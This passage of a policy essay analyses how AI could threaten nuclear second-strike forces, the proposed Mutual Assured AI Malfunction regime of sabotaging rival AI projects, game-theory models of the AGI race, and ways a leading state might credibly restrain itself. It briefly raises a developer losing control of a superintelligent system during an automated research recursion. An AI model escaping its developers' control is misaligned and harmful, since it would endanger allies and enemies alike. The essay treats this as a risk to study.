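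Horowitz thinks a state's confidence in its retaliatory force will matter most. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to let a machine make decisions faster than people can check them, but one that has doubts may accept an unreliable system because the alternative looks worse. The United States, Britain, France and China have said that they will keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on this in November 2024. A government would find such a promise hardest to keep if it expected its command system to fail within minutes.

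### Can countermeasures keep up?

According to Winter-Levy, much of the disagreement is about whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, an attacker might succeed in the meantime, even if the defender would eventually have restored its deterrent. Pimpale's estimates suggest that the outcome could differ between weapons.

| Threat | Time for the attacker to build it | Possible answer | Time for the defender to build it |
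|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites that follow trucks | Feasible now; first American launches planned for 2028 | Netting and decoys | Months |
| Surveillance that finds submarines | 2–4 years | A new class of submarine | 5–7 years at best |
| Defence against a weakened retaliation | 3–5 years | More missiles, better decoys, anti-satellite weapons | Varies; he expects several years' notice |

Mobile launchers do better than submarines in this comparison, although submarines are harder to find today. A navy can change its patrols and deploy decoys during a submarine's lifetime, but it cannot quickly replace the fleet. According to Baird Maritime's *Nuclear-armed submarines and US defence strategy*, the United States plans to have 12 new Columbia-class missile submarines by the early 2040s and to keep a deterrent at sea until the end of the century. If AI compressed decades of sensing research into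 a few years, many of those submarines would enter service after the conditions they were designed for had changed.

Pimpale may have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. He expected systems to manage software tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 they could often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even with faster software, engineers still have to run physical experiments, launch satellites and learn how to mass-produce working equipment. Pimpale considers production the largest technical uncertainty in both submarine detection and missile defence, because much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of people who have done it before.

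Armed forces also take time to test new systems and rewrite their plans, particularly when a mistake could start a nuclear war. Winter-Levy expects these delays to hold back an attacker even if AI improves from below human ability to far above it within months. The defender faces bureaucratic and budget delays too, but it can often use simpler measures, and it only has to preserve a reasonable chance that some weapons will get through.

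Some of an attacker's preparations would be easier to see than others. Rivals would notice 100,000 interceptors in orbit or an ocean full of drones, and would have years to respond. They might not notice if an intelligence agency learned to extract submarine tracks from data it was already collecting. Winter-Levy thinks this sort of advance could give an attacker a larger opportunity, because the victim would not know it needed to adapt. A government that waits for proof that its submarines are exposed may therefore act too late, so governments have reason to pay for decoys and a second kind of hidden weapon while their submarines still seem safe.

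## Can the threat to sabotage AI projects do the work of retaliation?

A government that fears for its nuclear deterrent can hide its weapons better, or it can try to stop its rival from developing the AI that might find them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on the threat to sabotage AI projects. It concerns superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper argues that a state trying to get superintelligence before everyone else would provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project, and that a state which expected this would have less reason to try. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after MAD.

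### Why a rival's data centre could look like a threat

A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else. That might give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate all its rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that promises of good behaviour would not reassure rivals. Russia, for instance, would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

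*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the danger will be greatest during an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research without humans. A lead of a few months could then grow into a huge one. The developer could also lose control of the AI, which would threaten its allies as well as its enemies, so even a friendly government might want to stop the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

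In the original proposal, a worried state climbs an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage and covert interference with AI training, then moves to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally threatens targets unrelated to AI. Starting at the bottom gives the rival chances to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to keep the regime stable. States would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate, and would build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections, eventually with help from AI, would let them distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that runs consumer services. States would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer sabotage them. The superpowers agreed to a similar vulnerability in 1972, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited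 their missile defences.

### Prevention must be far more reliable than punishment

Under MAD, a state punishes an attack after it has happened, while under MAIM it sabotages a rival's AI project before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Such sabotage is closer to preventive attack, because the saboteur acts while its rival is growing stronger rather than when the rival is about to strike. MAIM therefore shares the weaknesses of preventive strikes on nuclear programmes, which can miss hidden facilities and often have to be repeated.

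A submarine can still carry out its country's threat to retaliate a week after the country has been destroyed, but sabotage is useless once a rival has gained a decisive advantage. However, a state that sabotages a rival's project doesn't have to work out who attacked it, because it acts before any attack.

Sabotage also has to be much more reliable than retaliation. Let G be what a state gains if its project succeeds, K what it loses if sabotage stops the project, and s the chance that sabotage does stop it. If the alternative to racing is simply to stay where it is, racing pays when

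(1 − s) × G > s × K

so sabotage deters only if s is greater than G/(G + K). If superintelligence is worth 100 and the wrecked project 10, sabotage has to work more than 91 per cent of the time. In the nuclear model, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation was enough, because the attacker stood to lose a hundred times what it could gain.

| Gain from success | Chance of stopping the project needed if the state loses 10 | The same if it loses 1,000 |
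|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1% |
| 100 | 91% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

The LessWrong post *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that an enormous prize undermines deterrence, as the bottom row illustrates. The right-hand column shows why a saboteur might threaten much more than the project itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on such threats, because sabotage alone would only delay a determined state. MAIM would then deter by punishment, and the risk of war would be much greater.

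In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having rivals wreck it, so the state may as well carry on. This would be true if the state had to give up all AI, but under MAIM it would give up only its attempt at dominance. It would keep its ordinary AI, so it would still have something to lose.

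Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced regardless. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it would reveal its intentions by ignoring milder sabotage. Threats against recursion in particular might also push it towards less dangerous methods. These benefits are real, but they would only slow a bid for dominance, and the other states would still have to decide whether to fight to stop it.

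### The commitment problem

The leading state could try to avoid sabotage by promising not to abuse its advantage. But it would have to keep that promise after it became dominant, when nobody could force it to. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is a standard explanation of preventive war.

Suppose two equal states share territory and influence worth 100, so each has 50. One of them will soon be strong enough to take 95. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of winning everything but would lose 15 to the fighting either way, so each could expect to end up with 35. Both would rather keep their 50, but the declining state expects to have only 5 if it waits, so it fights now.

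In his December 2025 review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before gaining such an advantage that would bind it afterwards. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He raises the possibility of training American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. The United States might not want to accept such a strict limit, and China would need some way to check that it had. Delaney adds that even a dominant United States might find it too damaging to subdue China, particularly if some Chinese nuclear weapons remained.

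Those remaining weapons could solve the commitment problem. If the ability to retaliate let the declining state keep 40 instead of 5 after its rival had pulled ahead, it would do better to wait than to fight. The political scientist James Fearon expects nuclear weapons to keep this power. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match humans at most tasks, but Fearon also uses the term for superintelligence.

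Fearon argues that a disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, with no chance of a realistic test. The defender could also keep adapting. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, for example, the nuclear powers could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, a suggestion he credits to Andrew Lim. Like Schelling, he thinks the outcome of a conflict between nuclear powers depends on which side will accept more risk, so a state with far better AI could still lose if it cared less about what was at stake.

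If Fearon is right, retaliation still works and the case for preventive sabotage is much weaker. But leaders may disagree with him. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, writes in the same volume that stability depends more on what decision-makers believe about AI than on how quickly it actually advances.

Their beliefs also affect how much risk a saboteur would accept. Suppose China thought that American domination would be as bad as nuclear war, that an American project had a 20 per cent chance of leading to domination, and that sabotage had an even chance of stopping the project. China would then accept up to a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war to sabotage the project. If it put the chance of domination at only 2 per cent, it would accept no more than a 1 per cent risk.

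### Seeing the project in time

A nuclear attack is hard to mistake once the warheads land, but Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nothing in AI development marks the point at which a rival should respond. A state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI answers that automation increases gradually, and that waiting until that many systems are running leaves very little time to react.

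Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has taken down the power grid. This vague threat seems to work, but the example also counts against MAIM. If fear of American retaliation keeps China from attacking the power grid, it could keep China from attacking data centres too. Wildeford and Delaney make this objection using the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack.

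Even an agreed line is no use if nobody can see a rival cross it. Jason Ross Arnold explains why AI progress is hard to monitor in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but progress can also come from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less than comparable American models. Research is spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough may happen before spies can report it. Spying can also increase tension, because an agent who can monitor a rival's project can usually steal from it.

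In Arnold's example, the United States notices that China is stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages the project, which turns out to be a plan for a national cloud computing service. Even fairly good intelligence could lead to such mistakes. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is secretly bidding for dominance, and that a government's spies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of the years with such a bid and 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct. If a second, independent source of the same quality agreed with the first, the chance that the alarm was correct would rise to 81 per cent, but the government would have to wait for that confirmation.

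Waiting is difficult if each side also fears sabotage of its own project. In the spiral Arnold describes, a state expects its rival to attack once the rival thinks the state is close to superintelligence, so the state attacks first. In the RAND and Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps regards a long period of uncertainty as the main danger and argues that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. But without the transparency, a faster race would leave even less time to check whether an alarm was real.

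Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also think there would be time to respond, since most projections have a recursion lasting months to years. David Abecassis, another critic they answer, thinks it might take only days or weeks. If a saboteur needs three months to notice a recursion and another month to decide how to respond, it would have eight months to sabotage a year-long recursion, but a four-week one would be over before the saboteur noticed it.

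Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat is credible only if the saboteur can already see whether its rival has crossed the red line. MIRI would instead set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. These are easier to monitor, but restricting them would also delay much AI that threatens nobody. Miles Brundage, in the RAND and Perry World House volume, proposes agreeing on safety and security standards first and reserving military threats for extreme violations. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier red lines too, so they and their critics disagree more about whether threats can bring about a good agreement than about what it would contain.

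### Would sabotage work?

According to MIRI, damaging a training run only sets a developer back, because developers track a model's performance closely and can return to an earlier saved version. Complete physical destruction is also hard to achieve. The Stuxnet virus, for example, probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both but never stopped either. MIRI admits that the sample is limited.

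One of the three critics at RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM's basic threat is not credible because neither country can carry it out without using nuclear weapons.

AI that finds flaws in software could make cyberattacks more effective, but the benefit to MAIM would be limited because the state that most needs the threat of sabotage is the one that is behind. That state would usually have to attack with weaker AI than its target could use to find and repair its own flaws, and the target's defences could improve as its project advanced. A saboteur may also lose access whenever someone replaces a server or discovers the intrusion, whereas a missile submarine can stay useful for decades. Sabotage is therefore most likely to work early, when there is the least evidence that it is necessary.

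However, the saboteur may not need to stop the project permanently, because the threat comes from the gap between the two countries. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025. A six-month delay would have closed that gap if the United States had not delayed China in return. A reply under their article even counts stealing a rival's model as a kind of maiming, since it also narrows the gap. But a temporary delay is enough only for a state that is close behind. A state with no serious AI project of its own would have to keep sabotaging the leader indefinitely.

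The target could also make itself harder to hit by moving data centres underground or spreading training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to be slow and expensive, and would treat an extreme effort as a provocation. Their RAND critics Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. A company that leaves its systems open enough for Chinese intelligence to watch may also be exposing them to criminals.

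### Would anyone dare, and would the other side give in?

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and worry that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack and then to a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage is self-defence. Yet the target would probably see an attack on its data centres as aggression whatever the saboteur called it, especially if it believed its project was harmless.

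In his chapter, Mueller considers the same problem from the target's side. The target can protect its projects, threaten retaliation, or reassure the saboteur, for instance by sharing technology. He thinks retaliation would probably have to do more than inflict equal damage on the attacker's AI industry. If so, a target with strong nuclear and conventional forces could deter sabotage much as it deters other attacks, and MAD would protect the projects that MAIM is supposed to keep vulnerable.

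Delaney turned the dispute into three claims, assuming that the United States leads and China is the saboteur, and then estimated the probability of each claim if the previous ones are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | An important reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear deterrence may survive |
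| China will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | China may fear war, or expect to catch up |
| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or carry on in protected data centres |

Together, the three claims give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of holding back American AI. The low figure isn't mainly due to any one claim, since even if each were 75 per cent likely, the result would be only 42 per cent. The second and third claims are not independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

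Delaney treats whether MAIM is desirable as a separate question, which depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to use the extra time to make AI safe, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who wants MAIM to work would keep data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, while someone who would rather see the United States win would protect the data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

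### Two models of the race

Philip Root of RAND models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). In this game, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country and mutual sabotage is worth 1, while one-sided sabotage is worth 4 to the saboteur and 0 to its victim. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging too and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so each sabotages the other.

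Root finds that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium when the game is played once, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to work without anyone having to carry it out, but in Root's game both countries use sabotage all the time, as MIRI's players did.

Playing a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can make cooperation possible, because each player can punish the other later. But in Root's model, repetition makes the rivalry more unstable, as do the prospect of AI-designed "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible under some conditions once he includes growing dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control.

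An earlier RAND model shows why repetition may or may not help. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave out sabotage and let two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x of coming first. Accelerating is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, if

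(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 per cent, the left side is 24. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if the loss from the danger is 10, but not if it is 30. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

| Its own choice | Rival keeps to normal pace, c = 10 | Rival accelerates, c = 10 | Rival keeps to normal pace, c = 30 | Rival accelerates, c = 30 |
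|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 60 | 26 | 60 | 6 |
| Accelerate | 74 | 50 | 54 | 30 |

When the danger means a loss of 30, a country should hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but it should still accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate. The countries therefore need some way to reassure each other.

Adding sabotage to this model makes the result more favourable to MAIM. Suppose the danger lowers a country's payoff by 10, and the threat of sabotage cuts the chance that a lone accelerating country comes first from 80 to 60 per cent. Accelerating alone is then worth 58, slightly less than the 60 from mutual restraint. The threat can deter here without sabotage being nearly certain, because a country that holds back still has an even chance of getting AGI first and avoids the added danger. The 91 per cent standard applies to a state that would gain nothing by waiting.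 MAIM therefore works better if restraint leaves both countries with a good future, which is a reason to combine the threat with a deal.

Now suppose the game is repeated. The danger again lowers a country's payoff by 10, there is no sabotage, and both countries keep to the normal pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. A country that cheats can expect 74 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it arrives later. Leaving aside payoffs in the meantime, a country gains by cheating only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above 42 per cent. A round is in effect the time a country takes to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. The agreement can hold if inspectors notice within weeks and AGI is years away, but not if cheating can stay secret until AGI is nearly finished. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification.

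### More than two saboteurs

MAIM does not require exactly two powers, because any rival that can disable a project could deter it. Extra saboteurs add more to the threat than allied arsenals add to a secure nuclear force, because one such force is enough to deter an attack, while one saboteur may be far too unreliable. If each of four rivals has an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping a project, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 per cent, which is above the 91 per cent standard.

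But if all four governments rely on the same flaw in the target's software, one repair could stop them all. Each may also leave the others to take the risk, as bystanders did in the old coalitions, although covert sabotage is cheaper than sending an army. False alarms also become more likely, and one is enough to start a crisis. If each government has a 5 per cent chance per year of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance, the chance that at least one of the four will do so is 19 per cent.

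The target may then not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja see no problem in this for the saboteurs, since the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can trace the attack. But it is a problem for peace because, as in the model by Baliga and colleagues, a state that expects another to be suspected has less to fear from attacking, and the target may retaliate against the wrong country.

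The saboteurs may also want different things. The United States and China are both AI powers, states that can develop and run the most capable AI systems from their own resources, and each has projects the other could attack. Russia has far less to lose from a general halt to AI development. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a state in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

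An agreement between the United States and China to develop AI slowly together and monitor each other might therefore satisfy both but alarm Russia, which would face two countries pulling ahead instead of one. To remove Russia's reason for sabotage, the agreement would have to offer it something too, such as a share of the technology or a role in inspections.

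## Could an AI power absorb a first blow and still answer it?

The threat of sabotage works only while AI projects stay vulnerable. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, depends on each side having weapons that the other cannot be sure of destroying. An AI power might therefore prepare to survive an attack instead of threatening to strike first.

Whether surviving a first blow would deter anyone depends on what survives. It could be the AI itself, with the chips, electricity and staff that make it useful. It could also be the state's ability to keep governing, supplying its people and fighting, or a weapon for punishing the attacker, like the surviving warheads in a nuclear second-strike force.

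### Hiding a model is easy, but hiding its computers is not

An AI model is stored as weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A state could keep copies in fifty vaults for less than the price of a missile, and an attacker would have to destroy all fifty. This makes weights easier to protect from destruction than warheads, though each extra vault gives spies another place to copy them.

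Running the model at scale takes far more equipment. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the New Carlisle site in Indiana first, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 and Abilene in Texas about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch AI, a research group, expects about four in five of its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

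Epoch AI finds these sites through satellite pictures, building permits and company announcements, and sometimes estimates their power from visible cooling equipment. An attacker could choose targets from the same pictures, and wrecking the cooling would be enough to shut down the chips. The buildings of one data centre usually stand less than 10 kilometres apart, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb.

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued and a state took two years to rebuild its largest site after losing it, the record would grow about elevenfold in the meantime.

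China's sites are smaller. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That is equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), or roughly what the world's largest site had in August 2024. Horinger draws 170 megawatts. It uses about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing, so an equally capable Chinese site would be harder to hide.

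Destroying a few famous sites would leave many others intact. Michael Mazarr of RAND refers to hundreds of AI-related targets in each country in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Epoch AI's list also leaves out most sites below 100 megawatts, which are harder to find and may make up a significant share of the total.

A state could hide a reserve among these smaller sites. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 chips. A reserve of 2,500 chips could run 100 copies of the model on a few megawatts. But Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million H100s and could run over 40,000 copies.

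The main difference from warheads is that the value of surviving AI often depends on how much AI the attacker has. Twenty surviving warheads can destroy twenty cities no matter how many warheads the attacker has, but a hundred copies of a model may achieve little if they have to compete with the attacker's 40,000 at invention or hacking. Waltz called nuclear weapons absolute because they do not have to fight other nuclear weapons, whereas AI often has to compete with other AI.

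To retaliate with AI, a state also needs several things to survive at once. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines and researchers as possible targets. Suppose a state needs its weights, chips, power supply and key staff, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of surviving an attack. The chance that all four survive is only 66 per cent. In the earlier nuclear model, a state with twenty warheads had almost the same chance of being able to retaliate even when each warhead had only a 5 per cent chance of surviving, because it needed only one.

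### Why recovery is not retaliation

In the earlier model of an attacker's choice, a state's ability to rebuild its AI after an attack works like defence. It makes the attack less worthwhile by reducing the attacker's gain, whereas retaliation imposes a loss on the attacker.

Suppose the victim can quickly restore 90 per cent of what the attacker destroyed, which cuts the attacker's gain from 1 to 0.1. If the attacker faces no retaliation and loses almost nothing by attacking, it still gains and can attack again. But if retaliation would inflict a loss of 100, the chance of retaliation needed to deter the attack falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Resilience is therefore most useful to a state that can already retaliate, because it allows a weaker threat to deter an attack. It also gives the victim time to find out who attacked before responding.

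The same applies to the state as a whole. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure faster than operators can safeguard it. If hospitals, banks and power companies cannot work without a few large data centres, an attacker could shut them all down by disabling those data centres. The attacker would gain more from a strike, and the victim's government might be too busy restoring services to organise a response.

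*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, with different participants each time playing the American president's senior security advisers. It opened with a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to trace. Participants wanted more resilient infrastructure, faster ways of analysing AI and cyberattacks, and a detailed response plan, all in place before a crisis began. An exercise cannot show how a real government would behave, but these priorities fit the problem, because a government can restore electricity even when it does not know whom to punish.

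### What could the victim punish with?

The obvious way for the United States or China to answer a first blow is with the nuclear weapons it already has. James Fearon, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a nuclear state can answer any coercive threat, if the stakes are high enough, by raising the risk of nuclear war or using a few nuclear weapons. AI might add new ways to hurt another country's population from a distance, but Fearon thinks this would only add to a situation in which each side already holds the other's people hostage.

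A nuclear threat is easy to believe if an AI-enabled attack has killed large numbers of people or is about to destroy the state, but harder to believe after a cyberattack that ruined some chips in Texas and killed nobody. If wrecking a country's AI would let the attacker dominate that country, however, the attacker has more to gain and the victim has more reason to risk a nuclear response. As in border disputes, the threat is probably weakest against a series of small attacks. It is also weak against slow political manipulation, which may have no clear beginning. Fearon doubts that AI could persuade a huge majority of people of a single view, and expects it to cause more distrust and division instead.

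Conventional missiles could be a more believable way to answer an attack on data centres. Fearon thinks a state could protect its conventional missiles as it does its nuclear ones, by putting them on submarines, trucks and bombers. Both sides' data centres would then be exposed to retaliation, because computing power is concentrated.

But the United States and China would not lose equally if each destroyed one of the other's data centres. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, in the United States, will have cost $58 billion when complete, compared with $13.3 billion for Horinger, in China. Losing one site each would cost the United States more than four times as much, though it might set China back further if China had fewer sites to spare. A saboteur with no large data centres would lose almost nothing in such an exchange, so the victim would have to threaten something else the saboteur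 valued.

A state could also retaliate with a cyberattack. Threatening one is more credible than threatening a nuclear strike because carrying it out is less suicidal, and it can take effect within seconds if the state already has access to the attacker's systems. Malware hidden in a foreign power grid might also survive the destruction of every data centre at home. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had gained lasting access to American critical infrastructure.

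Cyber weapons make a poor second-strike force, however, because the attacker can disable them by fixing the flaws they exploit in its software. The victim also cannot prove that it has such a weapon without revealing where it is, and may not know how much damage it would do. Fearon says he does not know whether an AI could find every flaw its enemy was exploiting, but he notes that an AI that did so and also disabled the enemy's command systems could greatly strengthen a conventional attack.

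| Means of punishment | Damage | How soon | When the threat is believable | How a rival with better AI might block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enough to outweigh almost any gain | Minutes, or weeks later from a submarine | When the state's survival is at stake | By finding them, cutting off their orders or intercepting them |
| Conventional missiles | Billions of dollars at a few large sites | Minutes to hours | After a serious physical or cyber attack | By intercepting them or dispersing its data centres |
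| Cyberattack | Anything from a nuisance to a national blackout | Seconds, if access survives | After most attacks, if the rival thinks the weapon exists | By repairing its software |

None of these helps if the victim cannot tell who attacked it, which is a particular problem after covert sabotage. The victim also has to make clear why it is striking back, since a secret cyberattack might look like an accident or a new act of aggression.

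A state could plausibly answer smaller attacks with cyberattacks and missiles and keep nuclear weapons in reserve. But only nuclear weapons clearly do enough damage to deter a state that believes it is about to dominate the world. The AI counterpart of a second-strike force may therefore be the existing nuclear force, with lesser weapons added to make it credible in smaller conflicts.

### Riding out the arrival of AGI

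Frelinger and Mueller base their AGI Rideout strategy on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their two main proposals are that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less, and that it develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons quickly, before those weapons tempt anyone to start a war. The strategy aims to avoid disaster and keep American leaders' options open however the race to AGI turns out. It does not try to win the race or slow anyone down.

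According to an anonymous review of the paper, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), the measures include strengthening facilities, spreading them out, keeping spares and protecting staff. There would also be a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and an intelligence centre to watch rivals' AI.

The review also lists five assumptions behind an all-out sprint to AGI: that the United States gets there first, benefits quickly and keeps its advantage, that rivals refrain from preventive attack, and that society copes with the disruption. RAND considers these too fragile to rely on together. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about a third.

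The reviewer finds a contradiction in RAND's position. RAND doubts that spies could tell when a rival was close to AGI, but its strategy depends on them noticing dangerous uses of AI early enough to prepare a defence. The second task is easier when the danger is a large new weapon system, which is more visible than progress in an algorithm. New cyber weapons would be harder to see, so the strategy is weaker against them.

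The review also questions whether Rideout would be as cheap as RAND suggests, and whether China would see it as defensive. A country preparing a bid for dominance would also bury its data centres and guard its researchers, so Chinese leaders could not judge America's intentions from those measures alone.

Mazarr's plan addresses this problem more directly. He calls it "Resilient Equilibrium", and it has four parts:

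- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and would show restraint in using their own.
- Each would learn as much as it could about the other's progress and about the dangers of AI.
- The United States would keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind.
- It would disperse, conceal and defend its AI facilities, and prepare the rest of society to keep working through disruption.

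Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace came from secure retaliation, not a standing threat to strike first. He wants states to keep the ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools", but he does not specify which. Most of his measures would help a country recover, so his plan still seems to depend on existing weapons to punish an attacker.

### Could the stronger side tie its own hands?

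A resilient China might still fear that the United States would use superintelligence to destroy it as an independent state. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call such an act "trampling" and ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use AI this way even if it had a decisive advantage. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue instead for restraint in developing AI, which they consider the rational choice for both countries.

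Making a large sacrifice in advance would not prove good intentions. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive American government, and the government gives up 30 in some gesture of peace. Once it has its advantage, it ends up with 70 if it dominates and −30 if it holds back. It has lost the 30 either way, so it has the same reason to attack as before. An aggressive government would gladly make the gesture if that prevented a war before it gained its advantage.

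A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise is more useful. If the penalty is 30, the government still gains 70 from domination, compared with nothing for holding back. Raising the penalty to 120 turns that gain into a loss of 20, so even an aggressive government keeps its promise. The penalty must therefore be at least as large as the gain from domination. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to America's reputation would be enough, since a dominant state might no longer care what others thought.

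They also consider that a peaceful government might later become aggressive or be replaced by one that is. If China would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it should fight now if it puts the chance of such a change above 20 per cent. That assumes China is sure the United States will get a decisive advantage. If China thinks there is an even chance that such an advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it, the chance of domination is only 10 per cent, and waiting is better.

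This uncertainty is Patell and Guest's main reason for thinking modest measures could work. They suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI should behave, giving Congress more control over secret weapons and the decision to go to war, and appointing officials known for caution. None of these would reassure a government already certain that America would attack.

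Their more speculative proposals would give the promise force. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could destroy them. This would give the weaker side a means of punishment it could not build for itself. To escape that punishment, the United States would have to seize the chips as it attacked. The threat would work only if the chips stayed valuable enough for their loss to matter. The arrangement also conflicts with Rideout, because a rival could bomb the host or bully it into destroying the chips.

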